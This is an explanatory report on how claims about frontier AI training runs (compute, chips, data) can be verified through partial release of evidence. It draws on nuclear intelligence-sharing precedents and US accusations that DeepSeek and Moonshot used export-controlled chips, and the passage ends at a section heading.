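# Verifying frontier AI training runs through selective disclosure of evidence

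## What a training run leaves behind and what it means to release part of it

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, the run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and outsiders see almost none of it. A government may want to know whether a foreign company stayed under an agreed limit, or an author may want to know whether the data included her books. Most of the evidence that could settle such questions is held privately. The developer has the data and the logs, a cloud company may have billing records, and an intelligence agency may know where a shipment of chips went. Verifying a training run means checking a claim about it against such evidence. Researchers call the party making the claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier.

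Holders of evidence about a training run have reasons to keep it secret. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that states fear other states will find weaknesses in their military or industrial systems. Companies fear that competitors will learn what gives them their edge. In selective disclosure, the holder deliberately releases part of the evidence to a chosen audience and keeps the rest secret. How much this can prove depends partly on what evidence the run leaves behind.

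### From initial weights to finished model

A model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Before training, the developer usually sets them to random values. The developer also collects text, code or images, filters them, and cuts them into tokens, which average about three quarters of a word in English text. The training program takes a batch of tokens, computes the model's prediction of each next token, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

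Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write one such update as a function:

f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁)

Each training step takes the current weights θ, a batch of data d, and the optimizer state s, and produces new weights and a new state. The optimizer state is a running record of earlier changes that helps set the size of the next one. A large run repeats this step thousands or millions of times. At intervals the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, partly so that the run can resume after a breakdown. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. After this long phase, called pre-training, the developer trains the model in shorter rounds, using selected examples or trial and error. The last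 set of weights is the finished model.

Each stage leaves its own evidence, and different people hold it.

| Stage | What it leaves | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and purchase | Chip orders, leases, building permits, requests for grid power | Chip seller, cloud company, utility, local authorities, developer |
| Data preparation | The dataset, its version history, licences, filtering rules | Developer, sometimes data sellers |
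| Updates | Code, settings, error logs, chip utilisation, power use, network traffic | Developer; the cloud company for power, traffic and billing |
| Checkpoints | Dated copies of the weights | Developer |
| Finished model | Final weights and the model's answers | Developer; users for the answers; everyone, if the developer publishes the weights |

Erben and colleagues estimate that planning can begin three to twelve months before training, so some records predate the run. Once the run is under way, a careful developer can record much more. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists dataset versions, training scripts, the software environment, settings and random seeds, the type of chip, start and end times, and a checksum of the logs, all of which the developer can sign and tie to a specific finished model. The training transcript is a still fuller record that would let someone else repeat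 parts of the run.

The cloud company is a second source of evidence. It measures its customers' workloads for its own purposes, chiefly billing and performance monitoring, so it has figures that the developer did not produce. Those figures are less independent when the developer and the cloud company have close ties, and not independent at all when they are the same firm.

The finished model is evidence too. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points to a large literature on recovering pieces of training data from a model and on testing whether a given item was in that data. Tiny rounding differences in the weights may even identify the hardware that produced them.

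### Estimating the compute

Compute, the amount of calculation in a run, is the quantity that most rules on training refer to. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters. N includes only active parameters because many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

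A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would require an estimated 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the texts, but the omission is usually small. Erben and colleagues compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found a gap of about 6 percent.

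The same quantity can be calculated from hardware data as the number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × the share of that peak achieved. Suppose the invented run used 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (roughly Nvidia's H100), at 40 percent utilisation. It would take three million seconds, or about 35 days. A verifier with access to both sets of inputs can compare the results, but only coarsely. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two when someone has to guess an input, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of false reporting.

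This imprecision also affects legal limits. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has frontier capabilities, and its developer takes on extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for an estimate that developers judge, as best they can, to be accurate within 30 percent of the reported figure. The developer of the invented model could in good faith report 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, and still be within that margin.

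A compute figure also depends on what the developer chose to count. The European Commission lets developers leave out failed experiments and exploratory research, even where the lessons made the final run cheaper. They may also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another. A correct figure for the final run can therefore reveal little about how much compute the whole project used. The same caution applies to the costs that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published.

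### Selective disclosure and its neighbours

Full transparency would mean releasing everything from a training run to everyone. Liu and Sharma's "open training" comes close, since the developer publishes the training data, procedure, settings and weights. An "open-weight" release includes the weights and architecture but not the training data, and access through a programming interface gives users only the model's answers. By these definitions, most models the industry calls "open" are selectively disclosed.

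A leak differs from a release in that the developer has not approved it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "leak" for any unauthorised access, whether or not the material becomes public. A stolen checkpoint is therefore a leak even if one foreign agency keeps it to itself, while a log published with the developer's approval is not. In government, it is hard for outsiders to tell leaks from authorised releases, because officials sometimes pass secrets to reporters with a superior's quiet approval.

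Routine inspection takes the choice of evidence away from the prover. Under the START arms-control treaties, Russia allowed American inspectors to examine its missiles at random, a precedent that *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) cites for checks on AI chips. Random choice is a large advantage because a prover who picks the evidence will pick what helps the claim, and the audience has to wonder what the rest would show. Selective disclosure can still inform an inspection, for instance when an intelligence agency tells inspectors which building to visit.

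The choice of audience affects both the benefits and the drawbacks of a release. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain released intelligence about Russian plans. NDU Press (2023) distinguishes three intended audiences: policymakers at home and in allied countries, Russia itself, and the wider world. According to a foreword published by the U.S. Department of Defense (2026), the aim with respect to Russia was to deter the campaign or at least disrupt it. The two governments therefore had to persuade allies and unsettle an adversary with the same release.

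The audiences that matter most for training runs include the public, rival states and regulators. The public can rarely check raw evidence and relies on experts and journalists to do so, and anything released to the public also reaches every rival. A rival state may have its own intelligence to compare with the release, which makes it a competent judge, but it is often the party the secrecy is meant to keep out. A regulator can demand further documents and punish false ones, usually under a duty of confidentiality, but its powers are weaker abroad, and Erben and colleagues note that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

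A closed inspectorate is a body whose staff examine secret evidence and pass on only their findings. Carnegie and Carson explain in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) why states might want one. Governments often know of another state's violation and want to reveal it, but hold back for fear of exposing the people and techniques that obtained the information. A properly equipped international organisation can receive the intelligence and act on it without publishing it, but everyone else must then trust the organisation. Inspectors also remember what they have seen, whereas software, as Harack observes, can be built to retain and transmit nothing beyond the agreed result.

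### Four questions for every case

Credibility is the degree to which a particular audience, one that does not already trust the discloser, should move towards believing the claim. What matters is how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In the language of probability:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

A press statement that a run used 10,000 chips is about as easy to write whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is close to one and a sceptic should barely change their estimate. A cloud company's invoice is harder to fake. If a sceptic gives the claim a 20 percent chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4) and thinks the invoice is five times as likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false, the odds become 5 to 4, or about 56 percent. Credibility depends on the audience,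 so a foreign government that expects the cloud company to lie on request will use a lower ratio for the same invoice.

Rivals' reactions are whatever other parties do differently because of the release, including parties it did not address. They may hide their activities better, copy what they have learned, or publish evidence of their own. The Cipher Brief's *The Slippery Slope of Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine* warns that every public release of sensitive intelligence may end access to a source and prompt Russia to change its behaviour in ways that make it harder to watch. The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communication, lists this "adversary adaptation" among the main risks of such releases. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can also weaken a rule, because third-party states learn how common cheating is and feel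 more threatened by it. In their account, enforcers who understand this publicise violations selectively.

A developer cannot reverse a disclosure by changing its policy later. If it stops publishing logs next year, competitors will still remember the ones they have read. What it gives away includes collateral inference, which is whatever an observer can work out beyond the claim that the evidence was meant to support. Suppose the developer of the invented model publishes its training compute, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to show compliance with some limit, and elsewhere mentions 20 trillion tokens of data. Using the compute formula, anyone can divide the first number by six times the second and get 100 billion active parameters, a design detail that the developer may have meant to protect.

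The evidence released from a training run can concern compute or data. Compute evidence is about how much calculation took place, on which chips, where and when. Data evidence is about the content used to update the model. Some items, such as a checkpoint, can serve as both. The other three answers depend heavily on which kind of evidence is released.

### Why compute and data differ as evidence

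Chips have to be manufactured, shipped and installed, and large numbers of them in one place need a building, a power supply and cooling. Outsiders can see some of this without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest AI data centre it tracks, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing hardware as of November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and often infers power from the visible cooling equipment. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI (2026) also used a local utility's reports of power requests and a stock-market filing.

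The method also works abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts for New Carlisle.

Satellite images cannot show how the chips are used. At 40 percent utilisation, the Horinger site could complete the invented run in a little over four days, but the roofs and coolers would look the same if the site had been used all week to answer customers' questions. One site may also host many jobs at once. Baker and colleagues write of a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how it is used. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ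 at most in code and data.

Compute evidence is best at setting an upper limit on how much calculation a developer could have done. That limit depends on how many chips it had and for how many days, whatever the chips were doing. A developer can therefore prove that it did not carry out a forbidden run by showing that permitted runs account for all its chip time. Shavit's scheme relies partly on this reasoning, and so do Baker and colleagues, who add that the developer must have no hidden chips. Erben and colleagues also judge chip utilisation to be generally less sensitive than a model's architecture or the size of its dataset.

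Training data has no visible bulk, and the size of a cluster is a poor guide to how much data a run used. One small model in the European Commission's worked examples has 600 million parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly twice the data of the invented model for about one ninetieth of the compute.

Showing an inspector data is riskier than showing them a rack of chips, because anyone who can read a file can usually copy it. A dataset may contain copyrighted books, personal details or outputs from a competitor's model, which people could use as evidence in lawsuits against the developer. How the developer selected and filtered the data is also a trade secret that rivals could use.

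The data is also too large for anyone to read in full. Twenty trillion tokens is about 15 trillion words, which would take one person more than 100,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep. An inspector can only sample the data or search it by machine. Sampling gives a fair picture of what is common in the data but will almost certainly miss a few thousand documents that matter.

It is much harder to show that a training run did not use certain data than to show that it did. A developer can prove that a run used a particular book by producing one batch that contains it and connecting that batch to the run. Proving that the run did not use the book requires a complete list of batches and some assurance that no update took place off the list. Liu and Sharma criticise earlier statistical tests on this ground, because a model can show every sign of having trained on the declared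 data and still have trained on other data too. Even with a complete list, a search for the book's exact words will miss a paraphrase or a translation. A verifier can subtract declared chip time from a total to find what is unaccounted for, but there is no corresponding total for text.

### Fixing a record without showing it

Cryptography offers a partial remedy for the copying problem. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. Under the standard function SHA-256, "hello" gives a code beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same code.

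This lets a developer commit to a record now and show it later. Suppose that in March a developer writes "Run 7: 10,000 chips, 35 days", adds a long random string, and publishes only the hash of the combined text. In September, the developer gives an inspector the sentence and the string. The inspector computes their hash and compares it with the one from March. If the developer had changed even one digit, the hashes would differ. Without the random string, a rival could discover the record early by hashing every plausible combination of chips and days until one matched.

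Commitments suit selective disclosure because the developer can make many small ones. A single hash of an entire dataset could be checked only if the developer handed over all the data. Liu and Sharma's system instead commits to each batch as the run proceeds, so a verifier can later test particular pieces of data against the record. Shavit proposes that chips hash the weights in their own memory at random moments, so the hashes can be compared with what the developer reports.

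A hash commitment proves that a record has not changed since the day of the commitment, but not that it was accurate then. If the developer used 20,000 chips in March and recorded only 10,000, the hashes will still match in September. The inspector will need an invoice, a power meter or a chip's own log to find the other 10,000.

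## Nuclear intelligence given to inspectors and to the public

Sometimes only a foreign intelligence service has outside evidence about a secret activity. Governments have decades of experience releasing such evidence about nuclear weapons programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an inspectorate that reports to the United Nations, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can visit sites and take measurements, but they have no spies to help them find hidden sites.

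### The disclosure dilemma

In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised in internal debates that publishing the information would help other countries stop and punish Pakistan, but they withheld it. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) explains such decisions as a "disclosure dilemma", in which sharing a secret would help enforce a rule but also harm the state that shares it.

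Carnegie and Carson reason that rule-breakers usually hide what they are doing, so perhaps only one or two states have the satellites, intercepts or informants to detect it. Such a state often wants others to know, because proof of a rival's cheating can bring sanctions or diplomatic pressure. They call this gain the incrimination benefit. A state whose evidence implicates itself or a friend gets no such benefit, so it faces no dilemma and keeps quiet.

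Disclosing proof tends to expose how the state obtained it. If a government publishes an intercepted phone call, the target changes phones. An informant whose role is exposed may go to prison or die. Access to computer networks is especially easy to lose, and Carnegie, in *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, warns that exposing a cyber capability can quickly make it unusable. Carnegie and Carson call such losses adaptation costs. Sometimes the adaptation defeats the purpose of the release. Carnegie and Carson recount that after Germany published drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian forces went back to the graves and scattered the evidence.

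Releasing intelligence can make later collection harder, even when the release succeeds. In October 1962 the Kennedy administration published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which showed that the Soviet Union had broken a pledge and encouraged other governments to press for withdrawal. A CIA memorandum of March 1963 predicted that the Soviets would "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". That month the agency's director wrote that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. A release does less harm if the target already knows about the satellite or cannot afford to move its programme underground.

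A state could remove the sensitive details and publish only its conclusion, which intelligence officers call scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson see two problems with this. First, others often need the details to act. Peacekeepers who learn only that someone broke a ceasefire can neither check the claim nor follow it up. Second, the discloser nearly always has a stake in the outcome, so an audience without details has good reason to suspect manipulation. Suppose a sceptic thinks an accusation has a 20 percent chance of being true, and that the government would make it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the accusation raises the sceptic's estimate only to about 27 percent.

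Showing the full evidence to only a few allies protects the source better, but their support is seldom enough. In Carnegie and Carson's example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme but also need the support of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that decides what to do about violations.

A state can share secret evidence, such as a photograph, with a closed inspectorate without making it public, provided that the inspectorate has secure storage, strict rules for its staff and a reputation for unbiased technical judgement. If the inspectorate also has the power to enter sites, it can treat the evidence as a tip, send its own inspectors and publish what they find without releasing the original photograph.

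The secrecy does not have to be perfect. Let B be the benefit of enforcement to the informed state, C the cost of exposure and p the chance of a leak. The state gains by sharing when

B > p × C

If the benefit is 4 and the harm from a leak is 10, publishing (where p is 1) does more harm than good, but sharing with a body that leaks one secret in five is worthwhile because the expected harm is only 2. An official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few countries known for cyber-espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. Carnegie and Carson argue that the system was still useful because it kept everyone else out. That helps little if the country under suspicion is one of the few that can get in.

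### Evidence from the IAEA

Until after the 1991 Gulf War, nearly all of the IAEA's checks were routine accounting for nuclear material, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank. Inspectors then discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of Carnegie and Carson's book, explains that the agency began to accept intelligence from member states about other members. In Iran, for instance, the agency used American intelligence to insist on visiting more sites.

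Carnegie and Carson test their theory on this reform. They collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency, analysed the full set of nuclear proliferation cases, and compared the periods before and after the agency improved its protection of secrets. They conclude that the improvement led states to share more intelligence and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities.

The result on sharing is easier to accept than the result on facilities. A state that worries about leaks has an obvious reason to share more when leaks become less likely. Suspected facilities can become rarer for many reasons besides the agency's reform. In the early 1990s, for example, South Africa dismantled its bombs, Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other, and UN inspectors took apart Iraq's programme. Carnegie and Carson control for some other influences, but they also argue that the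 end of the Cold War made the reform politically possible. The end of the Cold War may therefore have helped to produce both the reform and the decline in suspected facilities. The number of suspected facilities will also fall if countries get better at hiding them.

Carnegie and Carson took their published documents on intelligence sharing from the IAEA and from American collections such as the CIA's reading room and the National Security Archive. Their data are therefore weak on exchanges that remain classified, which would not appear in those sources.

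Governments may also stay silent for reasons other than protecting their sources. Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken a rule. In a 2014 presentation of that argument, they modelled three governments: a violator, an enforcer that knows about the violation, and an onlooker that might build weapons too. The enforcer should publicise the violation if exposure will probably make the violator stop, or if the violation poses little danger to the onlooker. It should hide the violation if the violator will carry on anyway and the onlooker will feel threatened. They then sorted 13 cases in which American intelligence had concluded that a country had a nuclear weapons programme.

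| | US expected the country to reverse course | US did not expect it to |
|---|---|---|
| High risk that others would follow | Publicised: North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea | Hidden: Israel, India, Pakistan, Iraq before 1990, South Africa |
| Low risk that others would follow | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Brazil, Argentina |

All 13 cases fit the model, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers judged American expectations knowing how each case had turned out. The Israeli case has the clearest documents. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, thought public knowledge of an Israeli bomb almost as dangerous as the bomb itself. Pakistan is in the same cell of the table, so fear of setting off other weapons programmes may explain the silence of 1978 as much as the need to protect sources does. A confidential inspectorate can protect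 a source, but it doesn't help a government that wants to keep the violation itself secret.

### Leverage and the risk to inspectors

Carnegie and Carson warn that, under their own solution, a state that shares intelligence decides which violations to report, and the inspectorate usually cannot know what it has held back. The state therefore influences who comes under scrutiny. The United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country does, and according to *Briefly Noted* the agency has consequently looked harder at Iran than at American allies such as Pakistan. The comparison is not quite fair, since Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency has much less authority there. Carnegie and Carson reply that an organisation can assess fairly whatever intelligence it receives, even if the supply is unbalanced. Its analysts may then be unbiased, but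 their findings will still be one-sided if they only examine one side's violations.

James Acton, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) that inspectorates should use intelligence because they and intelligence agencies have complementary strengths. Intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of hidden activity. Inspectors are seen as legitimate, so they can enter a site and confirm or disprove an allegation. Acton accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both, but he considers it critical to verifying arms-control agreements and wants it to become more common and less controversial.

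The main danger for intelligence agencies is losing a source. Inspectors risk being misled by bad intelligence and losing the trust of the countries they inspect. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had spent a decade changing the IAEA's system without explaining the changes even to its member states. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes an argument that the IAEA's Board should set rules for how the agency receives and handles intelligence, because the present arrangement invites misuse and threatens the agency's independence.

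States sometimes have good reason to suspect inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN commission inspecting Iraq, to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Fear for his own safety was probably a major reason Saddam obstructed the inspectors, though many governments took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

Iran's case shows how going public can backfire. In November 2011 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, published allegations of military nuclear work there. Western governments applauded, but Russia objected that publicity would make the allegations harder to resolve. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) judged that Amano's report had increased the pressure on Iran, but that Russia might still prove right. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021) argues that a government caught cheating is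 more likely to come back into compliance if it can deny ever having cheated. Detailed public evidence makes that denial harder.

After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Iran International reported that parliament accused the agency of passing on intelligence that helped the attackers, and that a senior member claimed inspectors had carried spy chips in their shoes. In September 2026 the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran's foreign ministry responded that the agency's reports had become raw material for a case for war, according to ABC Color's *Irán acusa al director del OIEA de complicidad* (2026). Two months later a deputy foreign minister suggested that the agency probably wanted to inspect the bombed sites to assess how well American weapons had worked.

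These accusations suit a government that wants to keep inspectors out, and they are not evidence that the agency spied. But inspectors depend on the inspected country for access. By mid-November 2026 they had had no access to Iran's main nuclear sites for more than 16 months, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

### Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022

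On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs, along with drawings of mobile laboratories for biological weapons. This was an unusually large disclosure of intelligence. With war weeks away, the United States probably had less reason than usual to worry about losing access to Iraqi communications.

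The evidence was detailed, but much of it could not support the conclusion. The drawings relied mainly on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence had not questioned directly and who later admitted to lying. Powell interpreted one set of photographs, of vehicles at a munitions depot, as showing Iraq clearing out chemical weapons before an inspection. Nine days later Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspectors, told the Council that the activity could just as easily have been routine. If Blix was right, even sharp photographs of it had a likelihood ratio of about one, because routine work would have produced the same images about as readily as the removal of chemical weapons.

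Many Americans believed Powell, whose personal reputation was high. France, Russia and China still wanted inspections to continue, and they could also consult the inspectors then working in Iraq. In March the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that his staff had found no evidence that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for anything except rockets. Powell had presented the same tubes as probable parts for enriching uranium. The release could not bring about the disarmament the United States demanded, because Iraq had no stockpiles left to surrender. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March, and their search teams later found no stockpiles.

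Many people remembered this in late 2021, when the United States and Britain began warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. In December American officials gave reporters an estimate that Russia was planning an attack with up to 175,000 troops. In January Britain named a Ukrainian politician it said Moscow was considering to lead a puppet government. In February the United States said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with actors and corpses, as a pretext for war. When a reporter asked for proof, the State Department's spokesman pointed to his own statement, which he said contained declassified intelligence. The statement was a scrubbed disclosure of the kind Carnegie and Carson describe.

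The warnings about troops were easy to believe because commercial satellites photographed the camps and people living near Russian railways posted videos of tanks on trains. Russia's intentions were much harder to check. French and German officials could see the build-up but doubted that Vladimir Putin would order a full invasion, and Ukraine's president complained that the warnings were spreading panic.

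Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. The releases had failed to deter it, but the invasion proved the main warning right and restored some of the credibility that American intelligence had lost over Iraq. It is much harder to say whether the releases disrupted any Russian plans. The film Washington had described did not appear, but this would be equally expected whether the warning had stopped it or nobody had planned it.

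In neither case could the public examine the most sensitive sources. By February 2022, outsiders could confirm part of the story, and the rest was a prediction that would soon prove right or wrong. In 2003, the inspectors provided the independent check, and their findings increasingly contradicted Powell's.

### Applying the precedent to training runs

A government that learned of a forbidden training run abroad would face a similar dilemma. Its evidence might come from a hacked network or an informant inside a company, and the developer could shut off either one after reading about it in the news. As with the 2026 claim about DeepSeek's chips, the government would have to choose between making an accusation without showing its evidence and risking its source. It might also worry, much as Kissinger did, that news of one country secretly training a far more powerful model could persuade others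 to abandon their own limits.

No international organisation has an IAEA-like mandate to receive secret evidence about training runs, enter data centres and report what it finds. Carnegie and Carson argue that even a body with very limited powers could vet secrets if it had technical experts and could protect its files, and that a small organisation may leak less than a large one. Without inspections, though, such a body could only compare one government's submission with whatever others volunteered. For example, it could have told the Security Council that Powell's photographs were ambiguous, but it could not have inspected the tubes.

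Creating a stronger body may take a crisis. Carnegie and Carson find that states and officials tend to prefer existing arrangements until a shock forces them to reconsider. The IAEA was more than 30 years old when the discovery in Iraq led it to change its methods.

Another difference is that developers and cloud companies hold most of the records of a training run, whereas intelligence services collect most of the secrets in the nuclear case. Carnegie and Carson's theory does cover companies, which fear that competitors will adapt to what they disclose. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give the European Union its shipbuilders' input costs, saying that disclosure would put them at a disadvantage. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting trade secrets or hiding evidence of wrongdoing. A verifier faces the same uncertainty when a developer refuses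 to show its training logs.

Confidentiality can help here too. Carnegie and Carson report that when the World Trade Organization, which settles trade disputes, improved its protection of business secrets, disclosures became more common and trade deepened in the industries where those secrets matter most. Companies are also more willing to release old information. AI methods change quickly, so a developer might accept an inspection of last year's logs but refuse one of this month's.

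Their theory gives less reason to expect a company to hand over proof of its own violation, because neither the company nor its home government gains an incrimination benefit from doing so. An international body has little power to compel a firm (their example is Boeing), because only states have legal authority over the companies on their territory. The government with authority over a frontier developer may be the one that most wants the company to stay ahead of foreign rivals.

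Nuclear inspectors also have a physical substance to measure. They last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent as of 13 June 2025, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The IAEA considers that enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Measuring it still requires access, and the agency no longer knows where the uranium is or how much remains.

Uranium also leaves traces that are hard to remove. In 2018 Israeli agents took half a ton of nuclear files from Tehran. The files described facilities and activities that the IAEA had not known about, according to FDD (2019), an American advocacy group. For months Iran refused to let inspectors visit two suspected sites, but in 2020 they took samples there and found particles of processed uranium, so other governments no longer had to rely on Israel's claim that nuclear material had been present.

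A training run leaves no such residue in the building. Its operator can delete the logs, copy the weights to another country and use the same chips for something else. Inspectors following a tip could still count the chips and examine power records, which would help them test a claim about compute. The hardware's many legitimate uses might make a settlement easier, since an accused government could stop the run and insist that it had been ordinary commercial work. Inspectors would have nothing comparable to examine for a claim about training data, and the operator would choose which files to show them. The finished model is the closest equivalent to a uranium sample, because its weights may retain traces of the data and the hardware, but someone outside the company would have to obtain the weights.

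## The claim that DeepSeek trained on export-controlled chips, and the later fingerprint evidence

Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so outsiders can examine those models without inspection powers. Since February 2026, US officials had been accusing DeepSeek of training on export-controlled chips, but they had not shown their evidence. In November, an American researcher used published weights to test the accusation.

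The accusation concerned Blackwell, then Nvidia's most advanced generation of AI chips. American companies need a licence to export Blackwell chips to China, and nobody has reported that one was granted. Chinese developers had trained many of their earlier models on the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and the H800, a version made for the Chinese market.

### An accusation without evidence

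On 23 February 2026 an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained them (Reuters, carried by The Straits Times as *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). The story contains no photograph, document or chip count. In April DeepSeek released its V4 models, presumably the ones the official meant.

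This was a scrubbed disclosure, like some of the American warnings about Ukraine, but outsiders had less to check it against. Commercial satellites had photographed the Russian troops, but they could not show which chips were inside a building in Inner Mongolia. Unlike Colin Powell in 2003, the official was anonymous and so did not risk their reputation on the claim.

The claim agreed with an earlier press report. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* recounts that The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had acquired about 2,000 Blackwell chips. But a sceptic could not tell whether the official and the reporters had separate sources. If both relied on the same informant, the official's claim added little to the press report.

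The government was also still deciding whether DeepSeek could buy the H200, a Hopper chip that President Trump had agreed in December to let Chinese firms buy. Two former members of the Biden White House accepted the claim at once and used it to argue against such sales. Saif Khan said that the smuggling showed how short of chips Chinese companies were, so H200s would be a lifeline to them. Chris McGuire, quoted in The Telegraph India, said that companies which broke export rules could not be expected to honour a ban on military use. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, supported chip sales, arguing that they discourage Chinese firms such as Huawei from trying harder to catch up. Anyone who knew of this dispute had reason to wonder why an official was talking to reporters at that time.

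The replies contained nothing that outsiders could test. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, answered Reuters. Neither the Chinese embassy nor the foreign ministry denied that DeepSeek had the chips. The embassy complained that Washington was politicising trade, and Mao Ning, a ministry spokesperson, said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances.

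The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. Traces in the finished model would then support the accusation, but their absence would hardly weaken it, because the official could say that DeepSeek had removed them. The remark also served as a warning, because DeepSeek could read in the news, more than a month before V4 came out, that Washington had such traces in mind.

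In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, made a similar accusation under his own name. Five days earlier Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, a type of Blackwell, and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused Moonshot of distilling an American model. *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable* (Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen) reports that the Treasury secretary said the same day that he was considering sanctions, and that the Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) pointed out that Kratsios published no evidence.

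A later report, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), describes financing papers that Bloomberg had seen. According to these papers, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, another type of Blackwell, in Qingyang, China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers' owner, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor, had bought them from a firm that mainly sells alcoholic drinks.

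Moonshot disputed the papers and said it had no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Somebody may have corrected a mistake or hidden a fact, and anyone who saw only the later version would not have known that the records had changed.

Even if the papers are accurate, the contract cannot explain how Moonshot trained K3. The company released that model before August, and 32 servers of the usual type hold only 256 chips.

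### How starting weights record the chip

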